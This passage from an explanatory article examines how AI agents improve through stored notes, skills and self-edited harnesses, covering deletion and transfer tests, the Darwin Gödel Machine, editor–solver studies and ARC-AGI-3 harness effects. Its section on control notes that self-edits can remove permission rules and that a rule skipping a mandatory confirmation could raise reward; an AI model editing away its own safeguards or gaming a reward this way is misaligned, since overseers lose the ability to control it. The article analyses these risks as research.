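| Skills in the library at the end | 41 | 235 |
| Success in training, first round to last | 65.1% to 91.6% | 30.8% to 54.5% |
| Success on test questions, no rewriting | 52.3% | 17.9% |
| Success on test questions, full system | 66.0% | 38.7% |

The improvement during training is weak evidence of learning. The agent was retrying the same questions with feedback from a judge that had the answers, so some of the later successes may have needed only another try. The last two rows are much stronger evidence because the test questions were new.

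On Humanity's Last Exam, the full system answered about 70 more of the 342 test questions than the version without rewriting. Both used the same model, so the gain came from the rewriting and what it left in the store. Zhou and colleagues report that a skill refined on one biology question often helped with others. The gap on GAIA, about nine questions out of 65, is harder to interpret. Most of the skills that training improved were never used in the test because its questions were too different from those in training. Few of the improved skills could therefore have contributed to the gap, and some of it may be due to chance.

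The system does learn without updating the LLM, but its router is also a neural network, which Zhou and colleagues trained in advance on synthetic requests. This training probably made little difference. In a separate test, agents succeeded 80% of the time with the trained router and 79% with an off-the-shelf one.

### Deleting the store and moving it

Two simple tests can show where a gain like this lies. Suppose an agent running model A succeeds on 40% of a company's support tasks. It then works through 100 more tasks, saving notes as it goes, and its success rate on fresh tasks rises to 60%. Deleting the notes returns it to 40%. Someone then gives a copy of the notes to an agent running model B, which had been succeeding on 35% of tasks, and its rate rises to 50%. (All these numbers are invented.)

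| | Empty store | Store from model A's 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 35% | 50% |

The rise from 40% to 60% doesn't show what caused it. The developer might have released a new version of model A under the same name, for example, or the later tasks might have been easier.

Deleting the store rules out these explanations. Without its notes, the agent does exactly as well as it did at the start, so the whole 20-point gain depended on the store. A gain in model A's weights would have survived the deletion.

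After the store was moved, model B gained 15 points from reading notes about the 100 tasks, which it had never attempted. This shows that the notes are useful without model A. A gain in model A's weights could not have been moved this way, because one model's weights can't be copied into a different network.

The models still matter. The notes can't complete tasks without a model, and model A generated their text. To test whether it matters which model generated the notes, we could run model B through the same 100 tasks, starting with an empty store. If model B reached only 42% with its own notes, then 8 of the 15 points it gained with model A's notes came from using those notes rather than its own.

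Small samples can also be misleading here. If each cell of the table is based on 100 test tasks, a 20-point gain is about three standard errors and a 15-point gain is about two, so both gains are probably real. But the 5-point difference between them could easily be due to chance, so we couldn't conclude that model A makes better use of the notes.

If deletion had left the agent at 50%, half the gain would lie somewhere else, perhaps in a copy of the notes that the deletion missed or in files the agent had repaired during the 100 tasks. If the notes had not helped model B, they might have been corrections for mistakes that only model A makes. Giving model A equally long notes about unrelated work would be a useful control, since extra text in the context can change a score by itself.

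The version of Memento-Skills without rewriting comes close to the deletion test, because it lacks the skills that the full system acquired from its failures. Zhou and colleagues also claim that "any frozen LLM" can draw on such a library, but they ran every experiment with Gemini-3.1-Flash and never tested the library with another model. The theory they build on limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible performance, but that limit rises with the model's error when the nearest stored skill doesn't quite fit the task. A model that adapts skills poorly could therefore get less from the same library.

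### Stored text against weight updates

These tests show where a gain comes from, but not whether training would have produced a bigger one. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) directly compares gains with and without training, using eight methods. Most of its tests use Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with about 500 training examples at each stage.

Two of the methods change only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the system prompt and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE adds and removes entries in a written playbook. Four methods change the weights:

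- SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains the model on correct answers.
- SDFT does the same while holding the model close to its own earlier outputs.
- GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.
- SDPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

The other two, Cartridges and In-place TTT, compress material into numbers that the model uses alongside or within its network. They did little to help the model learn new tasks.

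| Setting | Text only | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, then finance, then biology | GEPA gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during the biology stage | SDFT finished at or above its starting score on all three |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia, November 2025 to February 2026 | GEPA had the best score on changed facts (up to 0.24 out of 1), but fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on unchanged ones | GRPO gained 1.6 points on average on changed facts and kept the unchanged ones |
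| Whether a share price rises after the company's annual report, 2015 to 2020 | GEPA and ACE did badly on future years | SDFT reached about 62% on future years |
| Chains of three tasks in a simulated Gmail | ACE's playbook raised a 32B model from 32.4% to 46.5% | SFT raised an 8B model from 0% to 40.0% |

Text does worse in the first row, but much of the gap comes from how the experiment stored it. GEPA carried one prompt from stage to stage, so rewriting it for biology could remove what had helped with finance. A harness that saved a separate prompt for each subject and loaded the right one wouldn't need to overwrite anything, and Memento-Skills does something similar with its router. Each subject also required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so losing one line about formatting could reduce a score to zero.

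On the Wikipedia data, SDFT's apparent damage to old facts disappeared when the researchers kept only real changes and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. In the original version, its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, but many of the supposed changes were only edits to formatting or lists. In the cleaned version, SFT and SDFT neither learned the new facts nor harmed the old ones, while SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22 on the last set of changes, against 0.17 for SDPO's untrained baseline. GEPA's 0.24 comes from the original version, so we can't compare it with those figures.

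I would put little weight on the share price results. Because the data stop at 2020, the last score for "future years" can be based on only one year's 50 test filings. A score of 62% means 31 correct, when guessing would get about 25.

In the Gmail tests, both approaches worked, but the comparison is unfair in two ways. The model given the playbook was four times the size of the one that was trained. The smaller model also trained on successful runs by a stronger agent, so its improvement came from another system's experience.

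The paper concludes that prompt methods alone are insufficient in most of its settings. That conclusion is reasonable for a small model with one evolving prompt or playbook. But the paper acknowledges that larger models and models that reason at length may behave differently, and agents usually run on those models.

### An exam with the weights frozen

Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of 11 models and 4 harnesses. Their exam has 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, the agent compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the older version, checks its security and writes a notice for customers. Each submission must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages about 27 items, and failing an assignment ends the task. The models' weights stay fixed throughout, but the harness keeps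 its stored notes and skills across all 120 tasks.

Each combination took the exam twice. The first time, it got one submission per assignment. The second time, if a submission failed, the combination got feedback on which part of the checklist it had failed and a chance to resubmit.

| Model and harness | One submission | Feedback and a second submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 42.2% | 47.7% |
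| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 27.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw | 11.3% | 10.0% |

The figures are shares of all 600 assignments, and the median gain across the 17 combinations was 5.3 points. An agent that wiped its notes after every assignment could still gain from feedback and a second attempt, so this figure doesn't necessarily measure how much the agents learned from experience. Zhao and colleagues point out that measuring retention would take a matched run in which the harness returns to its initial state before each task. Such a run would repeat the deletion test 120 times. The exam also has no condition in which the weights change, so it can't show whether training would have helped more.

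The pass rate was also higher on later assignments, which looks even more like learning but could have another cause. With one submission, the median combination passed the second assignment in 50% of the tasks where it had passed the first, and the fifth in 75% of those where it had passed the fourth. An agent may improve as it works through a task, but the pass rate would rise even if the harness stored nothing, because an agent reaches the fifth assignment only if it has passed the other four, and the tasks left by then are mostly ones that suit it.

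### Does it count as learning?

Some people reserve the word "learning" for changes to the weights. In the invented example, model A is the same function before and after the 100 tasks, and would give the same range of outputs for the same context. On this view, the model is like a clerk who does well only with the manual open. They can also point to the limits of text, since Hou and colleagues note that models use long contexts unevenly and that compaction can undo a hard-won improvement if the summary omits the reason for it.

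Others count any lasting improvement that a system gains from experience as learning. This is close to Tom Mitchell's definition in his 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, under which a program learns if its performance at some tasks improves with experience. The definition doesn't specify where the program stores what it learned. Zhou and colleagues share this view, and the company in the example probably would too, since 60% of its support tasks now get done, up from 40%.

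Much of this dispute is about what to call "learning". Both sides can agree that, in the example, the weights stayed the same, performance rose, and deleting the notes reversed the gain. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses the word in both senses. Its definitions treat a rewritten prompt as one form of continual learning, but it also says that the weaknesses of prompt methods are "calling for actual learning".

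Some disagreements would remain if everyone adopted the same word:

- **Can text give a model an ability it lacks?** A note can easily supply a missing option for a test command. It's much less clear that one could get an 8B model through three-step Gmail chains when it otherwise fails them all. The Gmail experiment could have helped to answer this, but it didn't report the small model with the playbook.
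- **How far does stored text carry over to new tasks?** Memento-Skills reused its skills widely on Humanity's Last Exam and hardly at all on GAIA, which suggests that the new task has to resemble an old one.
- **Does the benefit level off as the store grows?** A larger store covers more cases, but it also gives the harness more ways to retrieve the wrong entry.

Each definition also has awkward cases. If a programmer discovers `--db=local` herself and writes it in the agent's rule file, the system improves, but from her experience rather than its own. A log that nothing reads stores experience without improving anything, so the broader definition requires evidence of better performance as well as storage.

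Cartridges complicate the narrower definition. The method applies the same kind of training that sets weights to a block of numbers that the harness loads in front of the context, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Researchers classify such cases differently. Hou and colleagues put one system's trainable memory under parameters, while Zhao and colleagues put adaptive memory outside the main network in a different category.

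It helps to name the part that changed. Readers can't tell from "The agent learned the test command" whether a newly installed model will get the command too. If we write "The harness saved the test command in a file," they can tell that it will, provided the harness still loads the file.

### Deleting what the system has stored

Stored text is easier to delete than a change to the weights, but can still be hard to delete completely. Suppose the shop retires its local test database and someone removes the line about `--db=local` from the agent's notes. The option may remain in the script the agent saved as a skill and in a monthly summary the harness wrote from the notes. The agent then keeps running the old command, and whoever deleted the note may blame the model.

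*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) argues that a deletion has to reach every record derived from the original, including summaries, cached prompts and embeddings (lists of numbers that let software search text by meaning). The harness must therefore record where each derived item came from. Research has focused much less on this than on storage. Of the 435 works the paper surveys, 269 deal with retrieving stored state, 66 with forgetting it and 27 with rolling back its effects.

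Weights have no separate entry for `--db=local` that a developer could delete. Training adjusts a huge number of values at once, and each of them also contributes to unrelated outputs. A developer can go back to a version saved before the training, but that discards everything else the model has learned since. Retraining without the unwanted data removes it more thoroughly but can be very expensive. Further training to suppress the information is cheaper, but it may harm other abilities, and it's difficult to prove that no prompt will bring the information back.

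A partial exception is to train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a fixed model. Hou and colleagues describe several methods that keep one adapter per task. Detaching an adapter removes everything it contributed, much like deleting a file, but nobody can open the adapter and remove a single fact.

### When conversations reach the weights later

A developer may keep a user's conversation and train a later model on it. In that case, the session does not change θ, but months later its transcript becomes part of the experience e in a different update. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train future models on their chats and Claude Code sessions. Business customers had separate terms.

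Training on transcripts is separate from the agent's memory store. A user can delete every note on her laptop while a copy of the transcript remains on the developer's servers, and she can switch memory off without changing the training setting. Opting out of training later doesn't remove a conversation from a model that has already been trained on it. A saved note helps the agents that load it, whereas training on the transcript could slightly change the next model's outputs for everyone and probably won't preserve the particular fact she cared about.

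The delay can be hours rather than months. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it updates the model behind Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor records whether users accept or reject the suggestions, uses those responses as rewards in reinforcement learning, and releases new versions of the model several times a day. It reported that one cycle of releasing a version and collecting data for the next took about two hours. Tab doesn't work through tasks on its own, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here, but Cursor does update θ from its use. When one programmer rejects a suggestion, that can affect what other programmers see later the same day.

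## What changes when an agent is said to improve itself?

Cursor changes a model's weights when it trains on rejected suggestions, but most systems that researchers call self-improving agents change only the harness. In these systems, a model reads the records of earlier runs and edits the prompts, tools or code used to run it or another model later. An edit might change when compaction starts or how long a command may run. In Zhao and colleagues' notation, only s changes, as it does when a harness saves a note, but here s can include new software.

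### The loop, and what people fix in it

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, use a loop that most of these systems share in some form:

1. Software runs the agent on a set of tasks and saves the transcripts and scores.
2. A model in the role of editor reads these records and looks for causes of failure.
3. The editor returns a changed version of the harness.
4. Software runs the changed version on tasks and scores it.
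5. A rule determines which versions stay, and the loop starts again.

Models do the reading and editing and produce the agent's outputs during runs. Ordinary code does everything else, following choices people made beforehand.

In Meta-Harness, Claude Code running Opus 4.6 edits the harness, and a different model, such as GPT-OSS-120B, can do the tasks. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. One agent is improving another agent's harness, much as a human engineer would.

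Other systems come closer to the name. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had a coding agent edit its own code. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, gave a model nearly the whole harness to rewrite, starting from 49 lines. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, paired models as editors and users of the edits, so that a model sometimes edited for itself and sometimes for another. In all three, people fixed the following:

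| Fixed in advance | Darwin Gödel Machine | Xu | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Solve more coding tasks | Score higher on unseen tasks | Raise the pass rate |
| Test set | SWE-bench or Polyglot | Five benchmarks, with separate tasks for the final test | SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas, SkillsBench |
| Files open to editing | The agent's own Python code | Everything except the interface that calls the model and runs commands | Skills; on MCP-Atlas also the system prompt and memory |
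| Acceptance rule | The new version runs and can still edit code | The new version runs and stays within a line limit | None; each edit applies to the next batch |
| Budget | 80 new versions | Five rounds, with at most 500 new lines in the first and 100 in the last | The same for every pairing |

None of the three uses the obvious acceptance rule of keeping an edit only if the score rises. Xu's loop never compares the old and new scores.

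### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a real coding agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine, from May 2025, tests each rewrite instead.

It began with one simple agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. In each iteration, fixed code picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent's model reads logs of the parent's test runs and proposes a new feature, which the parent adds to a copy of its code. Software tests the resulting agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well. An agent that can still edit code joins the archive even if it scores below its parent, because a descendant may do better.

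Over 80 iterations, these edits let the file tool view selected lines and replace single strings. They also made the agent attempt a task several times and call a model to choose the best attempt. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, and on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The models' weights stayed frozen throughout. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did the tasks and wrote the edits. On Polyglot, OpenAI's o3-mini did the tasks while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits, so the "self-improving" agent used models from two companies.

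The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search but only 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Choosing the best of many candidates on 50 tasks favours those that got lucky, so the full-benchmark score is more reliable.

Zhang and colleagues call their system "a significant step toward self-improving AI". Their argument is that editing one's own code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. They tested this by removing parts of the system:

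| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; the latest agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With an editor that never improved, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. Letting the editor improve therefore added about 11 points, and some of that could be luck, since the paper reports repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot. Removing the archive lowered the score by 27 points. The archive therefore made the largest single contribution in this table, but people wrote both it and the rule for choosing parents, and the agent can't edit either.

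### Writing a good edit and making use of one

When a model edits its own harness and its score goes up, the model may be good at writing edits or good at following them. In May 2026, Lin and colleagues separated these two abilities by independently varying which model wrote the edits and which model did the tasks.

Seven models served as editors: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. All but the last also served as solvers. The tasks were 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, 500 requests from MCP-Atlas that each need several tool calls, and 86 jobs in 11 fields from SkillsBench. Software scored each task before the editor read the transcript, so no edit could help with the task that prompted it.

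```
gain(f, e)        =  pass rate of solver f with e's edits  −  pass rate of f without edits
rating, editor e  =  average of gain(f, e) over three solvers
rating, solver f  =  largest gain(f, e) over three editors
```

The best and worst editors differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any benchmark. Four of the seven give the picture:

| Editor | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
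|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +7.4 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | +8.2 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +5.9 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +6.8 | +1.0 | +3.8 |

On one SkillsBench task, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote a skill that helped Opus as much as the skill Opus wrote for itself. Without a skill, Opus left out a step that filters one type of event and scored 0.67. The two skills prescribed the same five steps, and Opus scored 1.0 with either.

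The two editors' results are less equal than the headline suggests. On MCP-Atlas, edits from Opus helped more than three times as much as those from Qwen3.5-9B, though both gains were small. On SkillsBench, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B led by 1.5 points, only slightly more than the 1.2 points a single task is worth. The results support the conclusion that using a stronger editor made little difference here, but not that Qwen3.5-9B is the better editor.

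Solvers differed far more. The table gives each one's largest gain, with its pass rate before any edits in brackets, starting with the strongest solver:

| Solver | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.6 (from 74.2%) | +3.6 (from 61.0%) | +5.8 (from 25.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 (from 73.2%) | +3.2 (from 54.0%) | +3.5 (from 24.4%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 (from 66.0%) | +3.6 (from 42.4%) | +15.1 (from 5.8%) |
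| GPT-OSS-120B | +15.8 (from 26.2%) | +7.0 (from 28.0%) | +7.0 (from 0.0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 (from 20.7%) | +4.3 (from 25.0%) | +1.1 (from 4.7%) |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.4 (from 3.6%) | +1.0 (from 3.6%) | +5.8 (from 0.0%) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-strength models gain most. They attribute the small gains of strong models to a ceiling, since these models already solve many of the tasks. A ceiling can't fully explain the SWE-bench results, where Opus gained a tenth of the 25.8 points it had left to gain, while Qwen3-235B gained nearly a quarter of its 79.3. Opus's remaining failures may be harder, though. On MCP-Atlas, Opus gained about 9% of its remaining points and GPT-OSS-120B about 10%, so the advantage of mid-strength models almost disappears. SkillsBench shows no clear pattern, as the paper acknowledges.

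Taking the largest of three gains also inflates every solver's rating. Two of the three editors lowered Haiku's score on SWE-bench, but its rating is still +2.4.

Qwen3-32B, the weakest solver, often failed to use the edits. On SkillsBench, it loaded a skill in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. After loading one, it followed the guidance in 14% of cases, compared with 76% for Opus, according to a model that judged the transcripts. In one run, Qwen3-32B named the right skill but put the request in a larger block that also contained its plan, and the harness rejected the whole block as malformed. The paper counts this as a failure of the model, but the harness also contributed, because a more tolerant parser would have loaded the skill.

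The differences between editors may also be small because the editors could change so little. On two of the benchmarks they wrote only skills, inside a harness that already worked. Xu's models could rewrite nearly everything, and each ran in the harness it had written. On separate tasks from the five benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 55.7 to 60.6, about level with its score in Codex (59.6). The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 46.5 to 37.2 because of faults in its own edits. Nobody has run Sol in Luna's harness, or the reverse, so we can't tell how much of the difference a stronger solver would have closed.

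### Other models and unseen tasks

Some improvements still help when the agent runs on a different model. Lee and colleagues found a harness for mathematics that raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search. Results for the Darwin Gödel Machine were mixed. Its best SWE-bench agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but its best Polyglot agent raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. An edit helps a new model to the extent that the model has the problem the edit addresses. Most models can use a better file tool, but a workaround for o3-mini's mistakes may do nothing for Claude.

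Self-improvement is harder to show on unseen tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the loop to learn from, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. Across three models, the average score on the final test was 63.2% both before and after the harness edits. They also found that running the original agent five times and letting the model pick its best attempt scored 72.3% on the whole benchmark, against 67.4% for five rounds of harness edits. Some of what looks like self-improvement may therefore come from trying the same tasks more often.

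Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *TransHarness*. They gave several editing methods the same runs on 100 tasks, then tested the edited harnesses on a different coding benchmark, DeepSWE, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the model. Meta-Harness's edits lowered the score from 73.2% to 69.0%, while those of their own method raised it to 76.4%. Their method attaches each piece of advice to a trigger and discards triggers that fire on nearly every run. The gain is under four tasks out of 113, and the paper's own method came out ahead, so other groups should repeat the test.

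Their paper also explains why good agents are hard to improve:

```
change in score  =  (1 − p) × r  −  p × q
```

Here p is the success rate before the edit, r is the share of failures the edit fixes, and q is the share of successes it breaks. The original Darwin Gödel agent had p = 0.20, so an edit that broke 1% of the agent's successes had to fix 0.25% of its failures to break even. At p = 0.732, the same edit has to fix 2.7% of failures. Meta-Harness's edits gained 12.7 points from the tasks they fixed and lost 16.8 from the tasks they broke.

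Xu's harness for Sol gained an average of 12.5 points on five benchmarks that the loop had never used. Almost all of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34 to 90. The 49-line harness had passed search results to the model in full, and on 65 tasks they were too long for the model to accept. The new harness truncated them, and the agent then answered 57 of the 65 correctly. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

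### When the weights change too

A few systems both edit the harness and train a model. In *Evo²* (2026), a model proposes harness edits and is trained on their outcomes, so its weights change along with the harness.

*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used one 12-billion-parameter model for every role in a customer-service agent. The original model wrote rules from failed conversations, and reinforcement learning then trained a small adapter for the agent. On airline tasks it had never solved before, the agent succeeded in 27% of attempts with the rules alone and 5% with the trained weights alone. On tasks it had always solved, it succeeded in 95% to 99% of attempts with the trained weights and 87% to 93% with the rules. Without the rules, the trained agent was hardly better at working out airline fees than it had been before training.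 Deleting the rules would therefore remove that knowledge from the agent, even though the model had trained with them in its context.

Helping to train a successor is different from self-improvement, because an agent that writes training code for its developer's next model may leave its own weights and harness unchanged. The new weights belong to another model, which someone still has to train, test and release. Zhang and colleagues imagined the Darwin Gödel Machine rewriting its own training script but left that to future work, and they say the frozen model limits their system. The system's rise from 20% to 50% is therefore evidence about what better software can get out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but very little evidence about whether agents can build better models.

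### What "self-improving" implies about control

Saying that an agent improves itself is accurate about who writes the code. Nobody on the research team wrote the string-replacement tool, and an operator who runs such a loop may end up with code that no person has read. But the phrase also wrongly suggests that the agent chose what to improve and judged whether it had succeeded. In these systems, people settled both by choosing the tasks, the scoring and the acceptance rule.

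Luna's harness shows how a weak acceptance rule can let harmful edits take effect. In the first round, Luna added compaction that always kept the system prompt and the task description but could delete anything else. Over the next three rounds, Luna cut the history kept after compaction from 480,000 characters to 48,000. In conversations with a simulated user, this deleted the user's requests, and the agent kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. Luna blamed the long runs on useless repetition in its notes, so each round made the fault worse. Luna wrote the edits, but they took effect because Xu's rule accepted any version that ran.

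A score check would probably have caught this, but it catches only problems that the score measures. In the customer-service system, the reward depends on the final database and on whether the customer received the required information. A rule that skipped a mandatory confirmation could raise the reward while breaking the company's policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model search for cases in which each new rule would violate the policy, which blocked 30 of 220 edits.

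Some systems keep less fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent also make the procedure for modifying the agent editable. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), one frozen model edits both its harness and the process that evolves the harness. The more a model can edit, the more it matters where the safeguards are, because an edit can remove permission rules stored in an editable file. Xu warns of this and put the safeguards where the agent could not change them, in the execution interface, the sandboxes, the network limits and a scan of test runs for cheating.

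File edits are at least easy to reverse. An operator who restored the 49-line harness would recover the nine points Luna lost, but the loop had no step for flagging that this was needed.

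## Why did one model score both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test?

Luna's agent failed because its harness deleted text that the model still needed. A similar loss explains the gap between two of the most quoted scores of September 2026, both from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another. The harnesses differed in how much of its own earlier work the model received in each new call, and neither gave it hints about the games.

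### The games and the scoring

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 turn-based games. The player gets a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a few controls, such as direction keys or clicking a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished, according to its paper on the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

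The score depends on how few moves the player needs. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about another harness for these games, gives the formula for one level:

```
level score  =  min( 1.15, (h / a)² )
```

Here h is the median number of moves among first-time human players who finished the level, and a is the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice the median scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times the median scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more in a game's score, which can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games.

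Only moves in the game count toward an agent's score, so the agent can reason for any length of time between moves, or run programs if its harness allows that, without lowering it.

A score of 100% is also higher than most people get, because many of them never finish. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

These rules date from April 14, 2026. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) points out that before then, the baseline was the second-best human player and each level's score was capped at 100%, so scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

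Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55, the Semi-Private set, are for testing commercial models over the internet, and the last 55 are for a competition. Both of Astra's scores come from the Semi-Private set.

### Astra under two harnesses

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and compacts long histories. (Hidden reasoning is text that the model generates before its visible answer. OpenAI's customers can't read it, but their software can have it carried over to the next call.)

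ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much of this text the model generates. These are the four highest levels, with the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
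| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores are the best in their respective columns, but they come from different rows, so they differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. The gap between harnesses is 35.9 points when both use max effort and 45.1 points when both use high.

Reasoning effort made a large difference under the Standard harness and almost none under the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so the 1.5-point difference between 98.4% and 99.9% could easily be chance. The gaps between the harnesses are far too big to be explained by chance.

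TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a more extreme figure, 96.7% under the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". But Willison, who had access to Astra, wrote that it doesn't support that setting, so the figure may be from a different reasoning effort level.

### How losing its reasoning can cost a model points

The best account of what goes wrong is OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, before Astra. It examines runs by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under ARC Prize's official harness. The harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

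In an invented game, the loss would go like this:

1. After a few moves, the model's hidden reasoning contains a theory that the red square slides until it hits a wall and that the yellow cell opens the door. It also contains two explanations that the evidence has ruled out.
2. The model returns its next move with a short note, "red slides".
3. The harness makes the move and builds the next context from past frames, moves and notes. The theory about the yellow cell is not in it, nor are the two rejected explanations.
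4. The model has to work out the game again from the record, and may settle on an explanation that it had already rejected.
5. Testing that explanation uses up moves. If the median person needs 20 moves and the agent takes 25, the level score falls from 100% to 64%. At 30 moves it is 44%.

OpenAI examined the harness itself and found that it discarded the model's reasoning. It also observed that, with reasoning retained, Sol spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies. The repeated tests in steps 4 and 5 are an inference, since OpenAI published no count of them. The claim that Astra lost points in the same way is also an inference.

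Dropping old messages makes the problem worse. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 frames. In one public game, people need about 50 moves for the sixth level alone. By the end of such a level, the opening frames would be gone, along with whatever they showed about the rules, whereas compaction would at least leave a summary.

No published score shows how much each setting contributes, because OpenAI and ARC Prize both report the two together.

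The squared formula magnifies differences in the number of moves. If Astra had finished every level at the same pace, 62.7% would mean about 26% more moves than the median human finisher, and 98.6% would mean about 1% more. Astra probably left some levels unfinished, so the real pattern was less even, but a moderate amount of repeated work could produce a gap this large.

This account also fits the table of reasoning effort. More reasoning per move should help a lot if the model must rebuild its theory before every move, and less if the theory is already in the context. The account fits the costs too. ARC Prize explains that runs at higher effort are generally cheaper because Astra needs fewer moves, and therefore fewer calls.

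The model could avoid some of the loss by writing better notes. The official system prompt in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper tells the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so it can put its whole theory there. The Standard score therefore partly measures how well a model writes notes for itself. Astra seems to be good at this. ARC Prize noticed that it turned the games into compact logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking them.

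### Did the score come "from a harness, not the model"?

The title of TNW's article credits the harness with the score and denies the model any part in it. Running Astra under two harnesses can't establish that, because the model stays the same. The missing test is a weaker model with the same features, and OpenAI's July experiment with Sol comes close:

| | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept, history compacted |
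|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (25 public games, run by OpenAI) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra at max (55 Semi-Private games, run by ARC Prize) | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness alone doesn't explain Astra's score, because Sol got only 38.3% with the same two features. The 60-point gap between the models in the last column is only approximate, since the rows use different games and different testers. But the choice of games is unlikely to account for most of the gap, because Sol's scores on the two sets under the official harness were 13.3% and 7.8%, only 5.5 points apart.

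It's unclear from the table which model gains more from the features. Astra gained more points (35.9 against 25.0), but Sol's score almost tripled while Astra's rose by about 57%. Astra also could have gained at most 37.3 points.

The 99.9% depended on both Astra and the adapter. Astra without the adapter scored far lower, and so did Sol with similar features.

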